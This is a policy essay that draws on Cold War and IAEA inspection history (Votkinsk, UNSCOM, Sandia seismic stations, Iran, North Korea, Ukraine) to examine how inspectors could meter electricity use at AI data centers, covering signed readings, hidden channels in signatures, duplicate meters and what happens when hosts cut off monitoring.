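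The canister opening limited the damage in March 1990 because it gave the Americans direct evidence about one missile and let the Soviets show that they were not hiding an SS-20. Negotiators had agreed on this procedure more than two years earlier, before anyone knew that CargoScan would be late. A similar fallback at a data center might let inspectors bring a portable meter or count the accelerators a fixed number of times a year, on dates they choose.

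The Americans and Soviets could also hold the missile while they negotiated. They put the railcar in a building, and on 9 March it still contained the same missile as on 1 March. A week of electricity use can't be held for later measurement, and a host would not shut down a 100 MW data center while diplomats talked. The $27,000 in fines at Votkinsk would pay for less than four hours of the data center's electricity at the $80 per MWh used earlier.

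One solution would be to leave the meter running during a dispute but lock its readings inside under both sides' seals. If the experts later accepted the meter, the inspectors would read the stored data. If they didn't, the host could have the data erased. No treaty has included this arrangement for an electricity meter, but it would let a host object without creating a gap in the record.

### Reciprocity

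Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how the Americans were treating the Soviet inspectors at Magna, Utah. Englund and Colonel George Connell, who alternated as site commander, regularly flew there to check. According to the official history, the Americans answered Soviet questions on two principles, that they should follow the treaty and treat the inspectors at both plants alike. Obstructing the American inspectors at Votkinsk would have invited similar treatment of the Soviet inspectors at Magna.

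It is harder to say how much this mattered in March 1990. The official history doesn't report any American threat to restrict the inspectors at Magna. The two posts also weren't equally valuable, because Votkinsk made some of the most modern Soviet missiles, while Magna had stopped making motors for the banned ones. The negotiations over long-range weapons may have been a stronger reason to settle, since both governments wanted the next treaty that spring. Podvig and Woolf find that treaty commissions work best when both governments want to avoid a political dispute, and that political commitment usually matters more than technical detail.

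Two countries that metered each other's data centers would have a similar incentive to treat each other's inspectors well. If only one of them accepted meters, or if an agency did the metering in a state that got nothing comparable in return, the host would have less to lose by treating inspectors badly.

### Living at the gate

The inspectors knew about each departure as it happened because they lived next to the plant. Phyllis Sanders, an American nurse who arrived in 1991, described the routine in a letter that the official history reprints. Every inspector worked 12-hour shifts several times a week in a small metal building full of equipment. Thirty people lived on about a hectare of land. They could leave only with an escort and had to ask 24 hours ahead, and the Soviets often refused.

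Inspectors on site can deal with events that an instrument can't interpret. When the lights briefly failed during the measurements on 1 March, the inspectors were inside the railcar and could wait and carry on. When the Soviets announced that they were taking the missile away, Peterson could ask for the canister to be opened before it left. If a meter in an empty electrical room records a similar event, inspectors can only ask about the gap in the record later.

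But resident inspectors are expensive. Harahan reports early estimates that all the American work under the treaty, including Votkinsk, would need up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year. Stationing thirty inspectors at each of ten data centers would take 300 people, more than the roughly 270 inspectors the IAEA had worldwide in 2020. An inspectorate might station people only at the few largest sites, or only for the first months, when disputes over the equipment are most likely, and rely on unattended meters after that.

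### Monitoring under START

In 1991 the two governments signed the larger treaty they had both wanted, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START. It limited long-range missiles, including the SS-25, so the Americans now had a reason to count missiles they had previously needed only to identify. After START took effect in December 1994, the monitors at Votkinsk worked under both treaties, and the Special Verification Commission discussed how to combine the two sets of rules and how to inspect new types of missile leaving the plant.

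When the INF inspections ended in 2001, the Americans stayed at the gate under START until that treaty expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, allowed inspections of missile bases but no permanent post at Votkinsk.

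## How can the host be sure that the instrument is not spying?

Inspectors seal a meter and sign its readings to guard against tampering by the host, but this leaves the host with a foreign box in its building that it may not open. The box could record more than the two sides agreed, or send messages that the host can't read. During the Cold War, Soviet negotiators treated inspection without disarmament as a form of espionage, and at Votkinsk they worried about how much of the missile CargoScan would image. A country that refuses an electricity meter on these grounds might be hiding a violation or protecting the trade secrets of its best AI company, and inspectors can't tell which from the refusal.

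### The UN's cameras in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM installed cameras at Iraqi sites, and radio relays carried the pictures to its office in Baghdad. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work as cover for eavesdropping. By March, US intelligence was alleged to have hidden listening equipment in the relay system and intercepted Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM's leaders. Richard Butler, who headed UNSCOM, denied that the commission had spied for any government.

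The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, so the reports of spying didn't cause the breakdown in inspections. But UNSCOM never went back. Its successor, which the Security Council created in December 1999, employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments. Hosts have been able to cite UNSCOM as a precedent ever since, and Iran has made similar accusations against the IAEA.

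The allegation concerned the equipment that carried the data, not the cameras. A relay is a good place to hide a transmitter because everyone expects it to transmit. An electricity meter would be less suspicious if it had no radio and sent its readings over a cable that the host provided and could monitor. The drawback for the inspectors is that the host could unplug the cable.

### The seismic stations

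In the early 1970s, Sandia National Laboratories was designing unmanned seismic stations that would be placed in the Soviet Union to check a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. Gustavus Simmons, whose team worked on the design, writes in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* that the United States needed data the Soviets couldn't forge. The Soviets needed to read everything that left the station, to be sure the Americans weren't using it to send information the treaty didn't cover.

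At the time, the usual way to authenticate a message was to add a pattern that the receiver expected and then encrypt the message with a secret key. If the decrypted message contained the pattern, it came from someone who had the key. But the host could not read the message without the key, and if the Americans gave the Soviets the key, the Soviets could also use it to forge messages.

In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise. The station would send its readings in plain text, followed by a short authenticator calculated from the whole message with a secret key. The Soviets could read the data immediately, but the authenticator looked random until the Americans later handed over the key. The Soviets could then recalculate the authenticator and check that it matched. To hide a message in it, the Americans would have needed to find a key that turned that day's data into the authenticator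 they wanted, which was as hard as breaking the code used to calculate it. The Soviets would have had to break the same code to forge data.

The Soviets still had to trust the Americans until the key arrived. Changing the key for each short block of data would shorten the wait to about the round-trip time of a satellite link, but not remove it. Public-key cryptography, which became publicly known a few years later, removed the wait. The borehole package would hold a private key and destroy it if anyone broke in. The Soviets would have the matching public key from the start, and could hold each message in a buffer until they had checked it.

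With the digital signatures described earlier, the readings can stay in plain text. The host can read them but can't produce a valid signature for a false one. Encrypting the readings would give the inspectors no further protection against forgery and would stop the host from seeing what was being sent. Draelos, in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommends public-key authentication for the multinational network that monitors nuclear tests.

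Simmons also saw that the Americans, having chosen the private key, could forge messages themselves, so the Soviets could dismiss an incriminating record as an American fabrication. This would be a serious problem if Washington wanted to convince the United Nations, though not if it only wanted to convince itself before leaving the treaty. His team's answer was to put several signing units in series, one built by the Americans, one by the Soviets and at least one by a third party. No party could then forge a record alone, and the Soviets couldn't disown one by publishing their own key. According to *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a later Sandia paper, each participant needs to trust only the part it contributed.

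Even if an electricity meter generates its own private key, the host can't be sure that no copy exists, because the inspectorate supplies the meter. A second signing unit, built by the host, would solve this. The inspectors would have to make sure that the record continued if the host's unit broke down, for instance by having the meter store its own signed copy before the host's unit signs.

### A message inside a signature

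Even when the reading is in plain text, its signature is a string of digits that looks random. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) shows how to hide a message in that string. In the simplest example, the device secretly has two private keys and uses the first to send a 0 and the second to send a 1. The host's one public key accepts signatures from both, so the host finds nothing wrong when it checks them.

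Some signature methods leave much more room. The ElGamal method, which Simmons analysed, uses a new random number for each signature, and small numbers are enough to show how it works. Suppose the public numbers are 23 and 5, and the meter's private key is 6. Its public key is the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. To sign the reading 9, the meter picks a random number r that has no common factor with 22. It then calculates two numbers:

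x = the remainder of 5ʳ ÷ 23

y = the number for which 6x + ry leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 22.

The signature is x and y. The host accepts it if 8ˣ × xʸ and 5⁹ leave the same remainder when divided by 23.

| r | x | y | Remainder of 8ˣ × xʸ | Remainder of 5⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| 7 | 17 | 15 | 11 | 11 |

Both signatures are valid for the same reading, but someone who knows the private key can compute r from x and y. If the inspectors have agreed with their engineers that an r of 3 means "no new hardware" and an r of 7 means "new hardware", the meter has reported something the host never agreed to, and the host cannot tell that r wasn't random.

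Simmons found that, with the large numbers used in practice, the hidden message can be as long as the open one. A modern signature with a 256-bit random number could hide up to 32 bytes. The meter described earlier signs 96 records a day, so it could hide about 3,000 bytes a day, or roughly a page of text. That would be enough to report when every large job at the data center started and stopped.

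In this version the receiver must know the private key, so inspectors who used the channel could also forge readings, and their signed evidence would be less credible to anyone who found out. Later cryptographers found a hidden channel in the ElGamal method that avoids this drawback. A cruder method also works without giving the receiver the key. The meter can send one bit at a time by trying random numbers until the last digit of the signature is odd or even, as required.

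A hidden message of a few bits can be enough to do damage. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery of such channels to 1978, when the United States, the host in this case, was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count its Minuteman missiles. Only some of the 1,000 silos would hold missiles, and the Soviets were to learn how many missiles there were but not where. Ten hidden bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, enough to identify any one of the silos. The background to this story is uncertain, though the mathematics doesn't depend on it. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that a reader familiar with Cold War missiles doubts the story, and that Simmons, writing twenty years later, no longer understood some of his own notes.

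The same blog reports that the US National Security Agency thought the channel would work in theory but would be easy to block in practice. One way to block it is to use a signature method with no random number, in which each message has exactly one valid signature. RSA, a widely used method, can work this way. The host can then check that the meter sent the only valid signature, provided the inspectors can prove that they didn't construct the key to allow extra ones. RSA's signatures are longer, but a meter on mains power can easily handle them. Cryptographers have also proposed a relay, run by the host, that helps make each signature so that the device can't choose the random number alone.

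The meter could still send information through the timing of its messages, for instance by transmitting a tenth of a second late to mean 1. The host can prevent this by collecting the messages and forwarding them at fixed times. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) describe a similar arrangement for monitoring nuclear warheads. Their "Red Box" checks that data came from authentic equipment, signs them and sends them to the host, which reviews them and forwards them to the inspectors. The inspectors get their data later and have to allow for this when they judge whether a gap is suspicious.

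### Taking a copy apart

These measures control what the meter sends, but not what it records. It could store detailed measurements for an inspector to collect on the next visit, or contain a microphone, so the host will want to open it.

If the host opens the meter before installation, the inspectors can no longer be sure what is in it, because the host could have altered it. If the inspectors then take it away to check it, the host has the same problem. The inspectorate can avoid this by supplying several identical meters. The host randomly picks some to take apart and another to install, and both sides guard the one to be installed from the moment it is chosen.

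The United States and the Soviet Union used duplicate equipment under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A new verification protocol, signed on 1 June 1990, let each side measure the other's larger explosions on site. The measuring side brought its equipment in identical sets, and the host chose which set would be used and which it would examine.

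Suppose an inspectorate delivers ten meters, and the host picks three at random to take apart and installs one of the other seven. If the inspectorate has rigged one meter, there is a 10 percent chance that the host installs it and a 30 percent chance that the host finds it. If the inspectorate has rigged five, the chance that the host installs a rigged meter without having found any is only 6 percent, because the host finds at least one 92 percent of the time. The inspectorate does best by rigging two, which gives it a 13 percent chance of success and a 53 percent chance of being caught. An inspectorate that expects to work in the country for years would be foolish to take that risk.

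The calculation assumes that the host recognises a rigged meter when it examines one. An extra antenna is easy to find, but a few altered circuits inside a chip are not. A simple meter with few chips would therefore help the host as well as the inspectors.

The inspectorate loses three meters, because it can never again trust a unit that the host has opened. It also has to assume that the host will study them for weaknesses, though Tolk and Zendel already advise it to assume that the host knows the design. For some instruments this is unacceptable. In 1979 the United States offered to set up a seismic station in the Soviet city of Obninsk, and the Soviets accepted a few months later. By then the Soviet Union had intervened in Afghanistan, and Washington had tightened its controls on exporting technology. Washington decided that it could not supply the equipment (van der Vink and Paine 1993,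 *The Politics of Verification*). Electricity meters are less likely to have this problem, because good ones are sold all over the world.

### More accuracy, fewer secrets

Equipment for measuring nuclear tests also shows how accuracy can conflict with secrecy. The American method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed at which the cable shortened gave the yield. But the result depended on the bomb's exact location. According to van der Vink and Paine, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons for an explosion near the 150-kiloton limit. The estimate also depended on the bomb's position inside its canister and the materials packed around it.

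An accurate measurement therefore needed information that bomb designers prefer to keep secret. A companion treaty, signed in 1976, covered explosions for purposes such as digging canals. Its protocol gave observers no access to the explosive device and forbade them to seek information about its construction. The 1990 protocols allowed monitors to take rock samples and to see the canister and how the host had placed it.

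Van der Vink and Paine think much of this intrusion was unnecessary. They argue that seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, with calibrated test sites, could have measured yields about as accurately as CORRTEX, to within a factor of 1.3. They also argue that American officials favoured CORRTEX partly to delay a complete test ban. Paine worked for an environmental group that wanted to end testing, but a 1988 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also found that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic methods. A host asked to accept an intrusive instrument should ask whether a less intrusive one would work as well.

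American officials had faced the same conflict when they tested how inspectors might watch the dismantling of nuclear warheads. Hafemeister's *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency* describes the experiment, which ran from 1967 to 1969 and used 40 real warheads and 32 fakes. Inspectors could see everything, and the test's final report concluded that they would learn classified information, but that redesigned facilities and equipment could protect it.

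Later agreements limited what inspectors could measure. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors at missile bases used neutron detectors to tell an SS-25 with one warhead from an SS-20 with three. The detectors measured the pattern of radiation outside the canister but revealed nothing critical about the warheads' design. A high-resolution gamma-ray detector would have revealed more. In July 1989, Soviet and American scientists pointed one at a warhead on the Soviet cruiser *Slava* for 24 minutes. The spectrum contained traces of uranium-232, which showed that the warhead's uranium had been in a reactor before enrichment. The INF inspectors didn't need that information to tell the two missiles apart.

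The START treaty allowed inspectors to count the warheads on a missile after the host had put an opaque cover over them. The cover had a bulge for each warhead, so inspectors could count the bulges without seeing what was underneath. If the number looked wrong, the host could allow a radiation measurement to settle it.

### American monitors at Russian blending plants

A host can also avoid foreign instruments by letting inspectors watch and test its own. The US-Russian *Agreement Concerning the Disposition of Highly Enriched Uranium Extracted from Nuclear Weapons*, signed on 18 February 1993, arranged for Russia to dilute about 500 tonnes of uranium from dismantled warheads into reactor fuel and sell it to the United States. The Americans wanted evidence that the uranium came from weapons, and the Russians wanted to protect their plants' secrets.

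A memorandum signed that September gave the American monitors the right to watch the Russians process the uranium, ask for samples, put seals on containers and read the shipping documents. When the Russians analysed samples on their own equipment, the monitors could observe and check its calibration with test samples. Any equipment the Americans wanted to bring in was "subject to agreement" by both sides. The two sides also had to avoid undue interference with the plants' work. If the Russians thought the monitors had gone beyond their rights, the two governments would consult promptly.

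The Americans at first had even less access to the point where the weapons uranium was blended down. Russia was to take its own measures to show that the right material went in. The Americans could watch the flows and the Russian measurements only if the two sides couldn't agree that those measures were sufficient, or if Russia expanded its blending capacity beyond ten tonnes a year. Russian monitors got matching rights at American plants, including the right to follow their uranium through the enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio.

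Access grew over time. From 1999 the United States installed its own instruments on the pipes at the blending plants to measure the flow and enrichment of the uranium continuously. Russia had a strong reason to cooperate, because the Americans were paying for the fuel. A host with an AI data center would receive no such payment, but it could also begin with limited access. Inspectors could first test the utility's meter against a portable one, and the host could accept a permanent foreign meter after a few years without incidents. Until then, the inspectors would have all the problems of shared equipment.

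### What power readings give away

A meter that records every second could reveal a good deal about a company's work. In a large training run, the accelerators typically calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results, so the site's power rises and falls with them. Suppose the 100 MW site draws 110 MW for 8 seconds while its accelerators calculate, then 60 MW for 2 seconds while they exchange results. The average is 100 MW, so a meter that records every 15 minutes would show 25.0 MWh each time, while one that records every second would show the dip every ten seconds.

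Now suppose the company's engineers halve the time for exchanging results. Each step then takes 9 seconds instead of 10, so the site trains about 11 percent faster. A competitor could see from the second-by-second record exactly what had improved and by how much. It would also show each time a fault stopped the run, which gives some indication of how reliable the hardware is. The 15-minute record would show only that energy use had risen to 26.1 MWh, which warmer weather or more servers could also explain.

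Longer intervals also make short increases in power harder for inspectors to detect. The table shows how much an extra 10 MW for 15 minutes would add to the reading for the interval it falls in.

| Interval | Readings per day | Increase from 10 MW over 15 minutes | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 86,400 | 10% | Length of training steps, faults, timing of runs |
| 15 minutes | 96 | 10% | Timing of runs, long faults |
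| 1 hour | 24 | 2.5% | Timing of runs to within an hour or so |
| 1 day | 1 | 0.1% | Total energy, approximate dates of large runs |

If inspectors accept differences of up to 0.5 percent, as in the earlier example, they would notice the extra power in an hourly total but not in a daily one. Hourly readings would therefore be enough to enforce a limit on a site's energy use, and would reveal far less than readings every second. An agreement that banned certain kinds of training would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would want to see the short-term pattern that the host most wants to hide.

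The meter could analyse the detailed readings itself and release only the result, such as an hourly total or a yes-or-no answer. Arms control experts call this an information barrier, and American and Russian laboratories used one to measure classified objects without releasing classified information. But the inspectors would have no detailed readings with which to check an unexpected answer, and the host might suspect that the meter was storing those readings. For plain totals, it would be safer to build the limit into the hardware, using a counter that adds up the energy and has too little memory to store anything more detailed. The host could confirm this when it took the spare meters apart.

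Delaying access to the data is another way to protect it. A rival would gain much more from knowing what a company is training this week than what it trained a year ago. The meter could send hourly totals promptly and keep the detailed record on site under both sides' seals, to be erased after a year unless someone disputed it. Inspectors could have the right to open the detailed records of, say, ten hours of their choice each year, much as the Americans could open eight canisters a year at Votkinsk. Delaying the hourly totals as well would hurt inspectors more. With a three-month delay, the site could run an undeclared 10 MW, enough for about 7,100 accelerators, for that long before anyone outside the country knew.

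The host's wish to read everything before it leaves also conflicts with the rule that the operator must declare its energy use before seeing the inspectors' reading. The two sides can satisfy both by agreeing on the order of steps. The meter keeps the day's readings locked inside until the host has made its declaration, then shows them to the host in plain text with their signatures, and the host forwards them. If the host refuses to forward an unwelcome reading, the meter still has a copy.

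The host would then learn each day how the inspectors' meter differs from its own, and could exploit a steady calibration error, as in the earlier example. Inspectors could reduce this risk by recalibrating the meter more often or narrowing the allowance. Accepting the remaining risk would probably be better than insisting on secret readings, because a host that can't read what the meter sends has a good reason to refuse the meter.

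## What happens when inspectors lose contact with their own instruments?

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran let the IAEA install cameras in its centrifuge workshops, an enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at Khondab. The agency has since lost the use of all this equipment. Inspectors first lost the right to see the readings, and later the readings stopped. Nobody has publicly shown that Iran falsified any of them.

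The workshops mattered because Iran could install uncounted centrifuges in a secret plant. The cameras covered the equipment that makes rotor tubes (the cylinders that spin inside a centrifuge) and bellows (the thin joints that connect the tubes). Counting the parts on a later visit would miss any that had already been removed, so the agency needed continuity of knowledge between visits.

### Recordings that nobody could watch

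The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began dropping its own commitments a year later. In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law ordering the government to stop inspections that went beyond the country's basic safeguards agreement. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned Tehran on 11 February 2021 that the agency might never recover the knowledge it needed to resume its work under the deal.

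Ten days later he was in Tehran negotiating a compromise, which he reported in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). The agency could continue "necessary" monitoring for up to three months. The instruments kept running, but the data stayed in Iran under seal and inspectors could not see them. If Iran returned to the deal, the agency would get the recordings and fill in the missing months. Iran's atomic energy organisation said it would erase them if American sanctions were still in place after three months.

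This compromise resembles the solution suggested earlier for a disputed electricity meter, which would keep recording with its readings locked inside. The two sides had to renew Iran's version repeatedly, and in May they extended it by a month, to 24 June. Grossi wrote a week before that date to ask what would happen next, but he still had no answer the day after it, according to a second IAEA report from 2021. The agency could no longer be sure that Iran would leave the agency's instruments running or keep what they had recorded.

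The equipment also needed servicing about every three months, and inspectors needed Iran's permission each time. Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, quotes Grossi telling the board that his confidence in the record "had been declining over time" because Iran had not answered requests for access. In September 2021 Iran agreed to prolong some of the monitoring and invited Grossi to Tehran. Western governments then dropped a planned resolution criticising Iran, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. Iran had learned that allowing a service visit could reduce criticism.

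An electricity meter with a year's storage and a long-lived battery would give the host fewer such opportunities.

### The damage at Karaj

In June 2021 saboteurs attacked a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made centrifuge parts. Iran blamed Israel. The IAEA had four cameras there, and the attack destroyed one and badly damaged another. When Iran showed inspectors the remains, the destroyed camera's recordings were missing.

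Iranian officials wanted to know whether the attackers had used the cameras, but Grossi rejected the idea. Iran let the agency install replacements only in December, after the agency had agreed to let Iranian security officials examine a sample camera. A host that finds a foreign instrument at the scene of an attack will probably ask for something similar, and the process will be quicker if the inspectorate already has spare units for the host to take apart.

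By then the agency could not rule out that the workshop had made parts in the meantime. The IAEA's 2022 report on verification and monitoring in Iran concludes that full continuity of knowledge about rotor tubes and bellows was no longer possible. The agency still hoped to check whether Iran's eventual declaration was consistent with the surviving recordings.

That is a weaker test. Suppose Iran declared that it had made 1,000 rotor tubes. If the surviving recordings showed 1,200, the declaration would be false. If they showed 900, Iran could say it had made the other 100 at Karaj while the cameras were out of action. That might be true, or Iran might have made 400 there and declared only 100 of them. Inspectors could not tell which from the recordings, no matter who had attacked the workshop.

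### Twenty-seven cameras

On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran for not explaining traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The same day Iran told the agency that it would have 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor and the flow meter removed. Inspectors took down the first cameras the next day, at a research centre in Tehran and two workshops in Isfahan, and stored them on site with their recordings, under the agency's seals.

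Iran said in its letter that this equipment went beyond its safeguards agreement. The agency's cameras under that agreement stayed, and inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants. Iran had therefore removed only the instruments with the weakest legal protection. If a data center agreement covered electricity meters only through a voluntary side arrangement, a host could remove the meters and still claim to comply with the agreement.

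Grossi told the board that if the stored recordings stayed under seal and the agency could reinstall its equipment after "no more than three to four weeks", it might still be able to judge whether Iran's declarations were consistent. After a longer interruption it would need "significantly more stringent safeguards measures". He did not explain the three-to-four-week limit. Presumably a workshop can make only a limited number of centrifuge parts in a month, so inspectors could allow for the most it might have made.

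The interruption lasted far longer than that. In May 2023, after Grossi visited Tehran again, the agency put cameras back in workshops at Isfahan and installed enrichment monitors at Fordow and at the smaller of the two plants at Natanz. The new cameras could not show what had happened in the eleven months without them, and Iran withheld their recordings from the agency. In its September 2025 report on verification and monitoring, the IAEA said it would never be able to restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges and how much heavy water Iran had produced.

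The same report lists when inspectors last verified each part of the deal.

| Subject | Last verified |
|---|---|
| Enrichment at the pilot plant, Natanz | 11 June 2025 |
| Enrichment at Fordow | 10 June 2025 |
| Stocks of enriched uranium | 17 May 2025 |
| Online Enrichment Monitor | June 2022 |
| Centrifuge manufacturing | February 2021 |
| Heavy water production | February 2021 |

The IAEA kept the flow meter at Khondab in service until June 2022, but the agency's heavy water data end in February 2021 because it never saw the later readings. When inspectors cannot collect an instrument's readings, they cannot use them until the host releases them.

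### The attacks of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Iran told the agency the same day that it was setting up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites that morning, so the agency cancelled the visit. The United States bombed three of the sites on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

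The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and the agency worked out the rest from how the plants had been running. The uranium contained about 265 kg of uranium-235. The agency treats 25 kg as enough for a bomb, so Iran had enough for about ten, after some further enrichment. The agency aims to check such material every month, but it hasn't seen any of Iran's since the attacks.

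The strikes also hit places where the agency had left its sealed recordings. The agency judged from satellite images that bombs had hit one building at the Tehran research centre and a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan. Nobody outside Iran can say whether the recordings survived. If they were destroyed, Iran could not hand them over even if it had kept every promise it made about them.

Negotiators who want a host to hold an electricity meter's readings should therefore arrange for a copy to be stored elsewhere. The host could encrypt the copy and send it to the inspectorate, which could not read it without the host's key. The host could still refuse to hand over the key, but a fire or a bomb at the site would not destroy the record.

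Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September 2025 but never published the text. UN sanctions on Iran returned on 28 September at the request of Britain, France and Germany. Inspectors still carried out ten inspections in October and November, at the Bushehr power plant and four undamaged sites in Tehran. On 20 November the IAEA's board asked Iran for more information, and Iran declared the agreement void the same day.

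Iran kept letting inspectors into undamaged sites for a while. By late February 2026 they had visited every one that contained nuclear material but none of the bombed sites, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its work there for the second time. Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1 June. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which Grossi issued three days later, lists what the agency could no longer verify: the size of the uranium stockpile, the number of centrifuges, and whether Iran was enriching or reprocessing. The agency also did not know where the new Isfahan plant was.

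A settlement seemed possible for a few weeks. On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran might dilute its enriched uranium on site while the IAEA supervised, but Donald Trump declared it over on 8 July. These dates come from Grossi's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published in Persian. Grossi reported that Iran had also kept inspectors out of two undamaged sites, the Tehran research reactor and a laboratory that had once separated plutonium, though inspectors had returned to Bushehr in September and October.

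He wrote that the agency could not conclude that all declared nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. He asked Iran for "incremental steps" that would let inspectors return. In October he said there was no sign that Iran was trying to repair its damaged plants. On 18 November he told the board that the agency had lacked continuous knowledge of the uranium for about 18 months (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

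Satellite pictures gave the agency some of the information it had lost. In February they showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. Without going inside, the agency could not tell whether people were clearing rubble, moving the uranium or sealing it in. A satellite could similarly show that a data center's cooling equipment was running, but not how much power the site used in the months when inspectors had no meter readings.

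### Could inspections guide the next attack?

Iran argues that it cannot open bombed sites to inspectors while the countries that bombed them threaten to do so again. Its diplomats told the agency in February that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". By November, Iran had made a permanent end to the war its condition for letting inspectors into the damaged sites. It fears that inspections could help an attacker choose targets, because a report on which underground halls had survived and where the uranium now lay would reveal what the earlier strikes had missed.

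This fear has some basis. In November 2025 the board, which includes the United States, asked Grossi to report the locations, quantities and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium. Iran's mission in Vienna also complained that Grossi's public remarks gave useful material to people with hostile intentions, in a note that Mehr News Agency (2026) published in Arabic. Inspectors made suspicion easier in May 2025, the month before the United States bombed Fordow, when they took some pages of the plant's design information to Vienna instead of leaving them at the site. According to the IAEA's 2025 report on Iran's safeguards agreement, the agency returned the pages within two weeks, called their removal an oversight and insisted that they revealed nothing that endangered the plant.

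None of this is evidence that inspectors' information guided the bombing. The United States had known about Fordow since at least 2009, and the attackers had their own satellites and spies. Grossi reported the traffic at the Isfahan tunnels on 27 February 2026, one day before the new attacks, but his information came from commercially available pictures.

The agency's reply to Iran is mainly legal. Grossi wrote on 3 February 2026 that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the end of perceived threats, and he has said repeatedly that nothing allows a state to suspend its safeguards agreement. He also offered to adapt the procedures to Iran's security concerns. Iran answers in its note that the agreement has no provisions for wartime. Both are right about the text, which has no provision for suspending the agreement or for inspecting a site that might soon be bombed.

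At the board meeting on 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Grossi had said that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility, but he had not condemned these attackers by name.

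Iran's own conduct weakens its argument. It reported four attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April 2026, yet inspectors were working there by June, so danger alone does not rule out an inspection. Fear of revealing bomb damage also does not easily explain Iran's refusal to open the undamaged laboratory and research reactor in Tehran. The argument is strongest for the enriched uranium, which inspectors most need to see and whose location an attacker would most like to know.

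The same problem could arise at a data center. If someone had bombed or sabotaged one, hourly meter readings would show the attacker how quickly the site was recovering. Two rivals negotiating over meters could agree in advance that after an attack the meter would keep recording, but inspectors would receive its readings several weeks late. The host would then have less reason to remove the meter, though inspectors would learn of a violation later.

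### Seals and cameras in North Korea

In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The IAEA put seals and cameras in the frozen plants, and its inspectors monitored about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The arrangement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme and the oil deliveries stopped.

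On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart its reactor and asked the agency to remove its equipment. About ten days later North Korean technicians began cutting the seals and disabling the cameras. The inspectors left on 31 December on North Korea's orders. On 10 January 2003 the country announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The seals and cameras had worked as well as the agency could expect. Within days, every government knew that North Korea had broken the freeze and which plants were involved. But the seals could not keep North Korea from cutting them, and the agency could not track the fuel rods afterwards. In 2003, North Korea claimed to have extracted the plutonium from all the rods. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

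Inspectors returned in 2007 under a new agreement and sealed the plants again. In April 2009 the UN Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, and North Korea told the inspectors to leave. They removed their seals, switched off their cameras and left within two days. North Korea carried out its second nuclear test in May. Since then the agency has had to rely mostly on satellite pictures.

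### Lost signals from Ukraine

Ukraine wanted the IAEA's monitoring to continue when Russia invaded in 2022. But Russian troops occupied the Chornobyl site on 24 February and Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear power plant, on 4 March. On 8 March the agency reported that data from its instruments at Chornobyl were no longer reaching its Vienna headquarters, and the next day it reported the same for Zaporizhzhia. Its instruments at Ukraine's other plants were still transmitting.

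Chornobyl lost its outside electricity supply on 9 March and ran on diesel generators for several days. At Zaporizhzhia, the occupiers controlled the site while Ukrainian staff ran the reactors. The agency could not immediately tell why the data had stopped. The link to Zaporizhzhia returned within days but failed again for about two weeks from the end of May. The Chornobyl link came back only in the spring, when Russian troops had gone and the agency's technicians could reach the site.

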